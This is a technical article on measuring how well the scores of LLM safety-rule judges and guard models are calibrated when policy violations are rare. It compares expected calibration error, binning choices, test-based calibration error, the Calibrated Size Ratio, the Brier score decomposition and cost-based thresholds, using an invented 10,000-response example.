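# Measuring the calibration of safety-rule judges when violations are rare

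## What does a judge's score claim, and how rare are violations?

Companies that run language models or online platforms write rules about what a text may contain. They have far more text than people can read, so language models now do much of the checking. A safety-rule judge is a language model that reads a text together with a written rule and decides whether the text breaks the rule. Some judges are general-purpose models that work from a prompt, while others are guard models, trained specifically for this job. A judge can return a score along with its verdict, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the text is a violation. A violation is a text that breaks the rule according to a reference label, which usually comes from a human reviewer.

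A judge is calibrated if, for every score *p*, a share *p* of the items with that score are violations. For example, about 85 of every 100 responses scored at 0.85 should be violations. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and observed rates across groups of items, weighted by group size. When violations are rare, nearly all the items a judge scores are harmless, so they dominate the average. The average can then stay close to zero even when the few high scores, which are the ones people act on, are badly off.

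### From a verdict to a number

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes the usual setup for testing AI agents, in which a judge reads the agent's trajectory (the record of its steps) alongside a written policy and answers safe or unsafe. Guard models for chat work in much the same way. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them. Most guard models first write a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" about a user's prompt or a model's reply, and after "unsafe" they name a category of harm from a fixed list.

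The rule is part of the judge's input, so its wording can change the verdict. Weng and colleagues reworded policies in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent in meaning. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when the same prompt is run again. A score therefore applies only to the wording the judge was given, and a reworded rule needs a new check.

With access to the model's internals, one can read the score off the verdict word. At each step a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number, its logit, and these numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. At the point where the verdict is due, the evaluator keeps the logits of the two verdict tokens, throws away the rest and rescales so that the two probabilities sum to one:

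$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ are the two logits, and the score depends only on the difference between them. If the "unsafe" logit is 1.73 higher, the score is 0.85. If the "safe" logit is 5.29 higher, the score is 0.005. The rescaling also hides how much probability the model puts on the two words combined. If the model puts 60% on "unsafe", 10% on "safe" and the rest on other words, the score is 0.86. The score is still 0.86 if it puts 0.6% on "unsafe" and 0.1% on "safe", although the model would then almost always write a different word.

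This arithmetic does not make the result a frequency. When Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt consisting of a single space, Llama-Guard2 assigned "safe" a sensible probability of 98.9%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigned it 29.4%, which is a score of about 0.71.

The other way to get a score is to ask the judge how confident it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Pinterest that returns a label, a short reason and a stated confidence. Asking works with closed models, whose owners do not release the logits. But the stated number is generated text, and it may not match the model's probabilities for the verdict word. Coarse numbers are also a problem when violations are rare, because a judge that answers in tenths cannot express 0.005.

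A judge's confidence is its probability for whichever verdict it gives, so it is the larger of the score and one minus the score. A judge that calls a response compliant with confidence 0.995 has given it a score of 0.005. Liu and colleagues define calibration in terms of confidence, so verdicts with confidence 0.85 should be correct 85% of the time. That definition pools responses scored 0.15 with responses scored 0.85, since both have the same confidence, but the two groups can be wrong in different ways.

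### Published base rates

The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all items that are violations. Pinterest measures its prevalence but keeps the absolute levels confidential, while Meta publishes some of its figures. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. For violent and graphic content, the figure was 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram.

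Those are mostly things people posted. For conversations with a chatbot, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. The violation would be a reply that handles such a message badly, not the message itself, so violations can only be a fraction of these small shares.

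*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, is the closest match to a judge reading model responses. They took roughly 100,000 public conversations and had each model under test write a new final reply. A GPT-5 Thinking judge graded the replies in 19 categories, from self-harm content to lying about tools, and the researchers compared the failure rates with rates from production traffic. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude across categories. A sample of 100,000 replies can register a rate as low as 0.001%, or one bad reply.

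These figures change over time. Violent content on Facebook rose by about a third in two quarters, which Meta puts down to real-world events. The rate for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to a change in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Sometimes the rule itself changes. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in YouTube's violation rate after a stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025.

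The base rate also depends on the unit counted. YouTube's rate, as Google's *Transparency Report* defines it, is a share of views, so a video with a million views counts a million times as much as a video with one. Dobi and colleagues also count views, whereas a base rate over responses counts each response once.

### The sets on which people test judges

Violations are much more common in test sets than in this traffic. Liu and colleagues list the safe and unsafe counts for eleven test sets. The lowest share of violations is 12.7%, in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from a public chatbot demo. Two other prompt sets contain only violations. Among the four sets of model responses, violations make up 16.5% of WildGuardMix, 45% of HarmBench, exactly half of SafeRLHF and 55% of BeaverTails.

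Newer work also balances safe and unsafe cases. *HINTBench* (2026), a test built from agent trajectories, has 400 unsafe cases and 136 safe ones, and controls for the imbalance by sampling the unsafe cases down to 136, so that half the cases are unsafe. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses a similar approach for its guard model's training data, with a target ratio of about 5.5 to 4 to 0.5 for safe, unsafe and borderline samples.

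There is a decent reason to test judges on sets with a higher share of violations than live traffic. At Facebook's rate for nudity, 1,000 items drawn at random would contain less than one violation on average, too few to measure how well a judge catches them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call a balanced labelled set the ideal for measuring a judge precisely, but note that rare behaviours are expensive to collect; their own two examples have 8.3% and 20% violations. The problem comes from applying a figure from such a set to live traffic without adjusting it.

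Even when a dataset is described as having a natural mix, its share of unsafe prompts may not match real use. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, trained a guard model for Taiwan on data with 7.18% unsafe prompts, which they describe as the natural distribution in real conversations with AI. But a language model wrote 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts on the team's instructions, and most of the others came from a bulletin board. The data from real chatbot use held 21,012 distinct prompts. Automatic filters picked out 930 of these for human annotators, who found 48 unsafe ones, or 0.23% of the 21,012. The true share may be higher, since nobody read the prompts that the filters passed over, but the filters would have had to miss more than 1,400 unsafe prompts for the rate to reach 7%.

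### One judge, 10,000 responses

In the following invented example, 100 of 10,000 responses are violations, so the base rate is 1%. That is about five times the highest of Meta's figures above, so real traffic will often be a harder case. The judge gives only three different scores to keep the arithmetic short, though no real judge would do this.

| Group | Responses | Violations | Observed rate | Original judge | Recalibrated judge | Constant judge |
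|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,700 | 50 | 0.515% | 0.005 | 0.00515 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | | | |

The original judge is nearly perfectly calibrated on the low group, where it predicts 48.5 violations and there are 50. On the high group, it predicts 85 and there are 40. It still ranks the groups correctly, because violations are more common in the group with higher scores.

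Two other judges serve as comparisons. The recalibrated judge is the same model with each score replaced by the violation rate observed at that score. It keeps the same groups of responses in the same order and changes only their scores. The constant judge gives every response 0.01. It is calibrated because 1% of the responses are violations, but its scores don't distinguish one response from another.

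A judge flags an item when its verdict is "violation". With a cut-off at 0.5, the original judge flags the high group, which contains 40 violations and 60 compliant responses. Recall is the share of all violations that the judge flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant items that the judge flags. Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on wrong flags, but their denominators, flagged items and compliant items, differ greatly in size when nearly everything is compliant.

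### What people do with the scores

The most direct use is blocking. Say that letting a violation through does harm $L$ and blocking a compliant response does harm $B$. For a response that is a violation with probability $p$, letting it pass costs $pL$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$, so blocking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If a missed violation and a wrong block are equally harmful, the cut-off is 0.5. The original judge scores the high group at 0.85, so the operator blocks it, which stops 40 violations but wrongly blocks 60 responses. Leaving the group alone would have been better, and the operator would do so using the recalibrated judge's score of 0.40, even though the ranking is the same. If a missed violation is three times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off falls to 0.25 and both judges lead to the same decision. A wrong score does damage here only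 when it falls on the wrong side of the cut-off, and a ranking alone doesn't show which side a group falls on.

A team that can review 300 responses a day needs only a ranking to choose which 300 to read. But the team can't tell from a ranking how many violations it will find, or whether the 301st response is worth reading. In the example, the middle and high groups contain 300 responses. The original scores imply 115 violations among them, but reviewers would find 50. When violations are rare, some false positives are unavoidable, and OpenAI says its own detection system has to accept them to reach useful recall. A manager who uses the scores to decide how many reviewers are needed still needs the scores to be calibrated.

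Platforms also use judges to track how common violations are, and developers use them to compare how often models break a rule. According to Collot and colleagues, the usual method is to count flags, and averaging the scores is less common. Counting flags is unreliable when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags just 0.1% of compliant items will be wrong in about half of its detections. In the invented example, the original judge flags 100 responses and there are 100 violations, but the totals match only because 60 false alarms happen to cancel 60 misses. Its scores add up to 163.5, which gives an estimated rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 1%. The recalibrated scores add up to 100, apart from rounding. The constant judge's scores do too, but its estimate would still be 1% for a new model that broke the rule twice as often.

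## Why can expected calibration error look good when the flags are wrong?

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the items into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $B$ is the number of bins. Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ items with an average score of $\bar{s}_b$, and a share $\bar{y}_b$ of them are violations. The calculation below uses ten equal-width bins, as does *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on imbalanced data.

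Multiplying each gap by the size of its bin turns it into a number of violations, which is easier to follow. The original judge's scores fill only three of the ten bins:

| Bin | Responses | Predicted violations | Observed violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 9,700 | 48.5 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 85 | 40 | 45 |

The gaps add up to 66.5 violations, and dividing by 10,000 gives an ECE of 0.00665. This average error of less than one percentage point looks excellent, even though only 40 of every 100 flags with a score of 0.85 are violations, rather than the expected 85.

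### Why the number stays small

ECE can look good mainly because it weights each group's gap by the group's share of responses. The high group has 1% of the responses, so its gap of 0.45 adds only 0.0045 to the total. Even if none of the 100 flagged responses were violations, the group would add only 0.0085. ECE also can't be larger than the average score plus the base rate, because the gap in each group can't be larger than that group's average score plus its violation rate. For a judge whose scores average 1%, on traffic with 1% violations, the maximum is 0.02. A judge would reach it by giving 100 compliant responses a score of 1 and everything else, including all 100 violations, a score of 0. On a balanced set, a judge that gave every compliant response a score of 1 and every violation a score of 0 would have an ECE of 1.

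The second cause is that ECE uses absolute gaps, which shrink along with the rates. Equal weights would not remove this problem. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a score of 0.49 where the true rate is 0.50 with a score of 0.0001 where the true rate is 0.01. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the second score looks slightly better, although it is too low by a factor of 100. In a group of 9,700 responses, a judge giving the second score would predict about one violation where there are 97.

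A third cause applies when the evaluator computes ECE on the judge's confidence in its verdict, as Liu and colleagues did for guard models. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) calls this the most common form of calibration. In the example, this puts the 200 passes of the middle group and the 100 flags of the high group in the same bin, at confidence 0.85. That confidence implies 170 correct passes and 85 correct flags, but 190 passes and 40 flags are correct. The judge's underconfidence about the passes partly cancels its overconfidence about the flags, so the gap is 25 verdicts (255 expected, 230 correct) instead of 65, and ECE falls from 0.00665 to 0.00265. An evaluator who has the scores can avoid this without extra work by binning on them instead of on the confidence.

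The constant judge shows the last cause. All its responses fall in one bin, where the average score and the observed rate are both 1%, so its ECE is exactly zero, lower than the original judge's. That result is correct, because the constant judge is calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) makes the same point with a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. Changing the bins or the weights wouldn't help, because any measure of calibration alone must give the constant judge a perfect score.

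How much this matters in practice depends on how people interpret a low ECE. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on a system that reads X-rays, reports an ECE of 0.018 for a classifier of radiology findings but calls its own calibration figures "close to meaningless" because most of the labels apply to fewer than 5% of the images. It recommends either comparing such figures with those of a constant predictor or not presenting them as evidence of quality. The comparison is strange for ECE, though, because a constant predictor set to the base rate has an ECE of zero, and no judge can score lower.

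### Bins when most scores are near zero

A real judge gives many different scores, so the bins matter more than they do in the example. With ten equal-width bins, 97% of the original judge's responses fall between 0 and 0.1, and ECE compares only their average score with their overall violation rate. Suppose half of the low group had a score of 0.0001, the other half had 0.0099, and all 50 violations were in the lower-scoring half. The judge would then rank almost all its responses backwards. But the bin's average score would still be 0.005, so the gap between predicted and actual violations would stay at 1.5 and ECE at 0.00665. Putting the two halves in separate bins would raise ECE to about 0.016.

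Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller but not larger, because errors in opposite directions inside a bin cancel out. They also show that for any set of bins there is a distribution of data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49, out of a maximum of 1. On a standard image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Matsubara and colleagues found that nearly all the predictions on two imbalanced datasets fell in one bin, so ECE did little more than compare the average prediction with the overall base rate.

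Adaptive calibration error uses bins that each hold the same number of items, which gives finer detail where scores are concentrated. In the example, ten such bins would hold 1,000 responses each and would reveal the backwards ranking in the low group. But they would obscure the error among the high scores. The top bin would combine the 100 responses scored 0.85 with the 200 scored 0.15 and 700 scored 0.005, so the gap between a score of 0.85 and a violation rate of 0.40 would shrink to a gap between an average score of 0.12 and a rate of 0.05. The total error would hardly change, at 0.00663.

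The choice of bins can change whether a model looks well calibrated. In *Calibrate*, Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) plot a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but is visibly off with equal-width bins between 0.5 and 0.9, the range where a judge's flags lie. Using more bins doesn't solve the problem either. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) computes ECE separately within each true class for clinical models and finds much larger errors on the positives, whatever the number of bins.

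An evaluator could choose bin edges by hand, for example at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, to keep low and high scores in separate bins. This helps with a plot, but it doesn't change the weights in expected calibration error, so the high-scoring bin would still have a weight of 1%.

### Bias in small samples

The cancelling inside bins makes ECE too low. Chance pushes it the other way, because a gap counts as positive whichever direction it goes. Even when a judge is perfectly calibrated, the observed rate in a bin will miss the stated rate by a little, and these misses add up. For a calibrated bin with score $p$ and $n_b$ items, the expected gap is roughly

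$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}$$

The recalibrated judge in the example has an ECE of zero, apart from rounding, on its own 10,000 responses. If its scores were the true probabilities, its expected ECE would be about 0.0012 on 10,000 new responses and about 0.0054 on 500. The original judge would average about 0.0093 on 500 responses, so a team with a sample that small could easily mistake one judge for the other.

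Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, generated artificial data whose true calibration error they could calculate, and compared it with the binned estimate. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-count bins were less biased than equal-width bins, and two corrections reduced the bias further. One subtracts an estimate of the part of each bin's gap that chance would produce. The other, ECE-sweep, keeps adding equal-count bins as long as the observed rate rises from each bin to the next.

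These corrections can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten image models. The method ranked best by the ordinary binned estimate matched the one ranked best by their closest estimate of the truth for three models, while ECE-sweep's matched for seven. Detecting miscalibration still took many samples: more than 10,000 for a miscalibration of 2%, in a simulation with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. That number doesn't carry over directly to a judge, whose scores are far from evenly spread.

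Bias correction does not fix the problem with the flags, however. Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, partly because this gives more influence to very bad predictions, which tend to do more harm. For the original judge the result is 0.0472. Subtracting the estimated noise lowers it only to 0.0469, because with 10,000 responses there was little noise to remove, and the correction leaves the weights unchanged.

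### Giving the flags more weight

Lane's review covers 82 calibration measures, and several of them change the weights or leave out part of the data. Applied to the original judge, with its three scores as bins wherever the measure doesn't dictate others, they give the following values:

| Measure | Change from ordinary ECE | Original judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive calibration error | Equal-count bins | 0.0066 |
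| Root-mean-square calibration error | Squares the gaps before averaging | 0.047 |
| Imbalanced calibration error | Makes the bins' weights more equal as the classes become less balanced | 0.16 |
| Region-balanced ECE | Gives equal weight to every bin above a minimum size, here 100 items | 0.18 |
| ECE@k | Uses only the *k* highest scores, here 300 | 0.22 |
| Maximum calibration error | Takes the largest gap in any bin | 0.45 |

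All these values describe the same set of scores, but the largest is nearly 70 times the smallest. A reported "calibration error" is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which measure they used.

ECE@k seems the most useful of these for a team that reviews a fixed number of responses a day, because it covers exactly the responses the team will read. Maximum calibration error fits a safety check better in principle, and Lane suggests it for critical applications, but it can depend on a single bin with few items and on where the bin edges are set. Region-balanced ECE has a similar weakness. If the minimum group size were 150 items, the high group would be excluded and the value would fall to 0.05. All six measures still give the constant judge a score of zero.

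### Testing each score against its bin

Matsubara and colleagues wanted a measure whose scale does not depend on the base rate. Their test-based calibration error is the percentage of items whose scores are rejected by a binomial test. For each item, the evaluator tests whether all the outcomes in its bin are statistically compatible with a violation rate equal to the item's score. If they are not, the item counts as miscalibrated.

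The method also sets its bins from the data. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the observed rate fails to rise from one to the next. This is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, in which "violators" are blocks that are out of order, not rule violations. Matsubara and colleagues added size limits, so each bin holds between 5% and 20% of the items.

Their first experiment shows the problem with ECE very clearly. They trained a logistic model on artificial data and tested it on 6,000 new points, with either the same share of positives as in training or a different one:

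| Positives in training | Positives in test | Test-based error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.3% | 0.0138 |
| 50% | 40% | 96.1% | 0.0963 |
| 50% | 60% | 98.8% | 0.1097 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.4% | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0% | 95.5% | 0.0094 |
| 1% | 2% | 92.3% | 0.0139 |

The model trained with 1% positives had an ECE of 0.0094 on data with no positives, lower than the well-calibrated model's 0.0138 on balanced data. When the rate of positives doubled from 1% to 2%, ECE was 0.0139, almost the same as the well-calibrated model's. The test-based error separated the good cases from the bad ones at both base rates.

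Results on real imbalanced data show the same pattern, although the true probabilities are unknown. On a dataset of web pages, five kinds of model had ECEs between 0.0043 and 0.0234, but their test-based errors ranged from 40% to almost 100%. The model with the lowest ECE had a gap of 0.54 in its worst bin. On a dataset of shellfish measurements, a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, had a slightly lower ECE than a neural network, but its test-based error was 34%, compared with 4% for the neural network.

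For a judge that rarely flags anything, the measure has three weaknesses that these experiments don't show. One is that it still weights bins by item count. With the example's three groups as bins, the tests reject the scores of the middle and high groups and accept those of the low group, so the original judge gets 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. That is lower than the well-calibrated model's 3.4% in the table above.

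The limits on bin size are also too coarse. The smallest bin allowed is a twentieth of the 10,000 responses, or 500, which is five times the number of flags. If the low scores varied slightly instead of being tied, the top bin would have to combine the 300 higher-scored responses with at least 200 low-scored ones, and about 10% of the bin would be violations. The tests would then also reject the low scores in that bin, although those scores are close to correct.

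A statistically significant error can be small. The low group's score of 0.005 is very slightly below its observed rate of 0.00515, and 10,000 responses are too few for a test to detect the difference. With a million responses and the same rates in every group, a test at the 5% level would reject that score, and the judge's test-based error would jump from 3% to 100%. The constant judge, whose score matches the overall rate, gets 0% at either size. The test-based error also takes longer to compute, about 72 seconds for 50,000 items against half a second for ECE, but that hardly matters for an occasional audit.

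### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object to ECE on other grounds. Being wrong by 0.05 at a confidence of 0.55 is a small matter. At a confidence of 0.95 it means twice as many errors as the model claimed. Their Calibrated Size Ratio therefore makes each error count for more the more confident the model was:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-\text{conf}_i}$$

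If a judge is calibrated and gives 100 verdicts with confidence 0.99, one of them will be wrong, and that error counts for 100. The average per verdict is 1, and the same is true at every other level of confidence. A ratio above 1 points to overconfidence, and a ratio of 10 means that a calibrated judge would need ten times as much data to produce such errors by chance. The method also calculates how far the ratio would vary for a calibrated model:

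$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\text{conf}_i}{1-\text{conf}_i}}$$

The distance from 1, in units of $\sigma$, then gives a "risk probability" through the normal distribution. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, there are confidences that keep ECE below $1/N$ while making the ratio arbitrarily large, because a single error made with near certainty is enough to inflate it.

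In tests on 15 real datasets, a model counted as risky if the ratio was more than one $\sigma$ above 1. A tree-based model's raw outputs were risky on 6 of the 15. After isotonic regression, which recalibrates by fitting a rising step function to the scores, they were risky on 11, because the function can assign a confidence of exactly 1 where its fitting data contained no errors. After Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve instead, they were risky on 3. Recalibrating a judge with isotonic regression carries the same risk, since a sample with few violations will often contain long stretches of scores without any.

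For the original judge, however, the ratio is 1.05 with a $\sigma$ of 0.14, which is no evidence of overconfidence. The 50 violations that the judge passed with confidence 0.995 count for 200 each, or 10,000 in total. The 60 wrong flags, made with confidence 0.85, count for less than 7 each, or 400 in total. The judge is close to calibrated on the passes, and they dominate the ratio. On the 100 flags alone, the ratio is 4.0, which is more than 12 times its $\sigma$ above 1. The Calibrated Size Ratio can therefore detect the problem if it is computed separately for flags and passes.

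The ratio is good at catching confident misses. If the judge gave a single violation a score of one in a million, that response alone would add 100 to the ratio, while ECE would barely change. A single wrong reference label could have the same effect, so the response behind a high ratio needs rechecking before the error is attributed to the judge. The published simulations also differ from the rare-violation setting because they drew the two classes in equal numbers. In them, $\sigma$ averaged 12.6 for a set of scores in which most confidences were near 1, so a moderate problem in such scores could go unnoticed. Like the other measures, the ratio gives the constant judge a perfect result, which for the ratio is exactly 1.

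### Observed and predicted violations among the flags

A much simpler check is to divide the number of violations among all items above a threshold by the sum of those items' scores. For the original judge at a threshold of 0.5, this gives 40/85, or 0.47, so the flagged items contain slightly less than half as many violations as the scores predict. At a threshold of 0.1, the ratio is 50/115, or 0.43. The ratio has no weights that could dilute the result, and a manager can use it to correct a forecast of how many violations reviewers will find.

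Errors can still cancel above the threshold. If 50 responses scored at 0.95 contained 30 violations and 50 scored at 0.55 contained 45, the scores would predict 75 violations and there would be 75. The ratio would be a perfect 1 even though the scores were badly off for both groups. The ratio is also noisy when there are few flags. With 100 flags, chance alone could put it anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.58. It also leaves out responses below the threshold, which contain 60 of the 100 violations. The constant judge has no scores above 0.5, so it gets no result rather than a perfect one.

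### What ECE is still good for

The best reason to keep ECE is that it includes scores below the threshold, which the ratio among the flags ignores. Suppose the original judge had scored the low group at 0.05 instead of 0.005. It would flag the same 100 responses, and the ratio among the flags would still be 0.47. But its scores would add up to 600 violations instead of 163.5, so a team that estimated prevalence by averaging them would report 6% when the true rate is 1%. ECE would rise from 0.00665 to 0.05.

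More generally, if the evaluator computes ECE on the scores, the average score can't differ from the true base rate by more than ECE. In the original example, the scores average 0.01635, which is 0.00635 too high and just within that limit. Weighting by item count is appropriate for estimating prevalence.

ECE is hard to interpret without the base rate. A judge that gave every response a score of 0 would have an ECE equal to the base rate, which is 0.01 in the example. The original judge's ECE of 0.00665 is only a third lower. At the rate Meta reports for nudity on Facebook, this all-zero judge would have an ECE below 0.001. Matsubara and colleagues raise a related problem for models in production: ECE can change when the base rate does, so comparing ECE over time isn't enough to tell whether the judge or the traffic has changed.

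## Does the Brier score do better?

Any measure of calibration alone gives the constant judge a perfect result, so an evaluator also needs a measure that rewards a judge for separating violations from compliant responses. The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

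Here $s_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant response. Lower values are better. In the running example, a violation that the original judge scores at 0.005 adds 0.990 to the sum. A compliant response scored at 0.85 adds 0.7225, and a violation scored at 0.85 adds 0.0225. Over all 10,000 responses, the original judge's squared errors add up to 105.5, for a Brier score of 0.01055. The recalibrated judge gets 0.00832 and the constant judge gets 0.00990.

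The Brier score reveals the fault that ECE missed, since recalibration improves the score by about a fifth. But it also ranks the constant judge, which rates every response the same, above a judge that flags 40 of the 100 violations.

Exaggerated or timid scores don't help a judge. If a response has a true probability $q$ of being a violation and the judge scores it at $s$, the expected squared error is

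$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the score, so the expected error is lowest only when $s$ equals $q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The same algebra shows where a judge's Brier score comes from. Within a group of responses that share a score, the observed violation rate takes the place of $q$. The group's mean squared error is then the squared gap between its score and its rate, plus the rate times one minus the rate. Averaged over the groups, that last part equals the same expression for the base rate, minus the spread of the groups' rates around the base rate. This gives

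$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{s}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the base rate. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, credit this split to Murphy, who published it in 1973. Uncertainty depends only on the traffic. Resolution measures how far the judge's groups differ in their violation rates, so more is better. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, and less is better.

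| Judge | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00990 | 0.00158 | 0.00223 | 0.01055 |
| Recalibrated | 0.00990 | 0.00158 | 0 | 0.00832 |
| Constant | 0.00990 | 0 | 0 | 0.00990 |

The original judge's miscalibrated probabilities worsen its Brier score more than its ranking improves it. The high group accounts for 91% of the reliability term, compared with 68% of ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The square root of the reliability term is 0.0472, the root-mean-square calibration error reported earlier. That figure alone doesn't indicate whether the error is serious, but comparing the reliability term with resolution does, since both are in the same units.

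However, the total Brier score can't replace separate measures of calibration and resolution. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that a low Brier score proves good calibration among the common mistakes in clinical research. A badly calibrated judge with high resolution can get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated judge with low resolution.

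With a real judge, many scores occur only once, and a group of one response always has an observed rate of 0 or 1. Binning the scores brings back the arbitrary choices required by ECE, and the three terms no longer add up exactly because scores vary inside a bin. Prati and Johari also state the identity for rates estimated by isotonic regression, which needs no bins. But when the sample has few violations, the fitted steps will partly follow chance, which makes the estimates of both reliability and resolution too large.

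### The skill score

Brier scores tend to be small when violations are rare. If a judge gives every response a score of 0, its Brier score and ECE both equal the base rate. Hoessly notes that a constant forecast of the base rate $b$ scores $b - b^2$, and warns against comparing Brier scores between populations with different rates. A judge with a Brier score of 0.10 on a balanced test set is doing well, because the constant forecast there gets 0.25. The original judge's Brier score of 0.01055 is about a tenth of that judge's, but it is worse than the constant forecast gets at the original judge's own base rate.

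The skill score puts the result on a common footing by measuring the improvement over that constant:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A judge with perfect foresight would score 1, and the constant judge scores 0. The original judge scores −0.07, and the recalibrated judge scores 0.16.

A judge with negative skill may still be useful. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, give a similar example from insurance claims. They fitted a linear model to the logarithm of claim costs, and converting its predictions back to money biased them badly. On a comparable skill measure, based on a different scoring function, the model got −1.33 on the test data. Correcting the predictions raised this to 0.24 and left the resolution unchanged. A judge with negative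 skill may likewise need only recalibration, and the resolution term shows whether its scores distinguish violations well enough to make that worthwhile.

A skill of 0.16 doesn't mean the judge is poor either. The recalibrated judge finds a group that makes up 1% of the traffic and has 40 times the average violation rate. Its skill is still low because half the violations are among 9,700 responses that it can't tell apart. Hoessly notes more generally that even the true probabilities can score close to $b - b^2$ if most of them are near the average.

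A difference in Brier scores can also be due to chance. Fissler and colleagues describe a t-test on the item-by-item differences between two models' errors. In the example, the constant judge's score is better than the original's by 0.00065, with a standard error of 0.00083, so 10,000 responses are too few to establish which judge has the better Brier score.

### What a missed violation costs

Whether 60 false alarms are a fair price for 40 caught violations depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $c$ be the cost of a missed violation relative to a false alarm. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier cut-off for blocking, $B/(B+L)$, by $B$ turns it into the threshold

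$$t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad.

To compare judges across thresholds, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$, which keeps their ratio at $c$. The average loss per response at threshold $t$ is

$$R(t) = t\,\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} + (1-t)\,\frac{\text{misses}}{N}$$

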